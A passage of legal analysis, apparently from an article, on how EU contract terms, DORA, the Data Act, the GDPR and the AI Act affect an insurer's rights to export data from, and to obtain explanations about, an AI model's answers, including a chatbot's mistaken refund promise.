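The reach of a broad phrase such as "customer content" depends on how the contract defines it. If it includes everything the service generates for the customer, it probably covers memories. If it includes only what the customer uploads and the answers it receives, the contract's export and deletion terms may not cover memories or search records.

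The Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* contains clauses that the insurer can compare with the provider's. Morrison Foerster found the draft version generally more favorable to customers. A large provider may refuse to negotiate, but an EU insurer can still insist on terms that DORA or the Data Act requires.

### Receiving data and learning how an answer came about

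A complete export would give the insurer 10,000 policies, the memories and perhaps the 19 chunks that reached the model. The insurer would still have to remove chunks and rerun the model to find out which ones led to the refund promise. None of the export rights described here requires the provider to run these tests, or to keep the old model available so that the insurer can run them.

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but the insurer would owe it to its customers. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. The AI Act adds a similar right for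 many decisions based on high-risk systems.

A chatbot's mistaken promise probably isn't such a decision, but an automatic refusal to pay a claim could be. The insurer would then have to explain a result that depended partly on a hidden ranker, an encrypted summary and a model it can't inspect. Its rights against the provider cover data, documents and security controls, so it might have to give an explanation it has no clear right to obtain.

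Under the AI Act, systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must log which database they searched and the input that produced a match. The insurer needs roughly this kind of record, but the Act sets no such minimum for an assistant that searches insurance policies.
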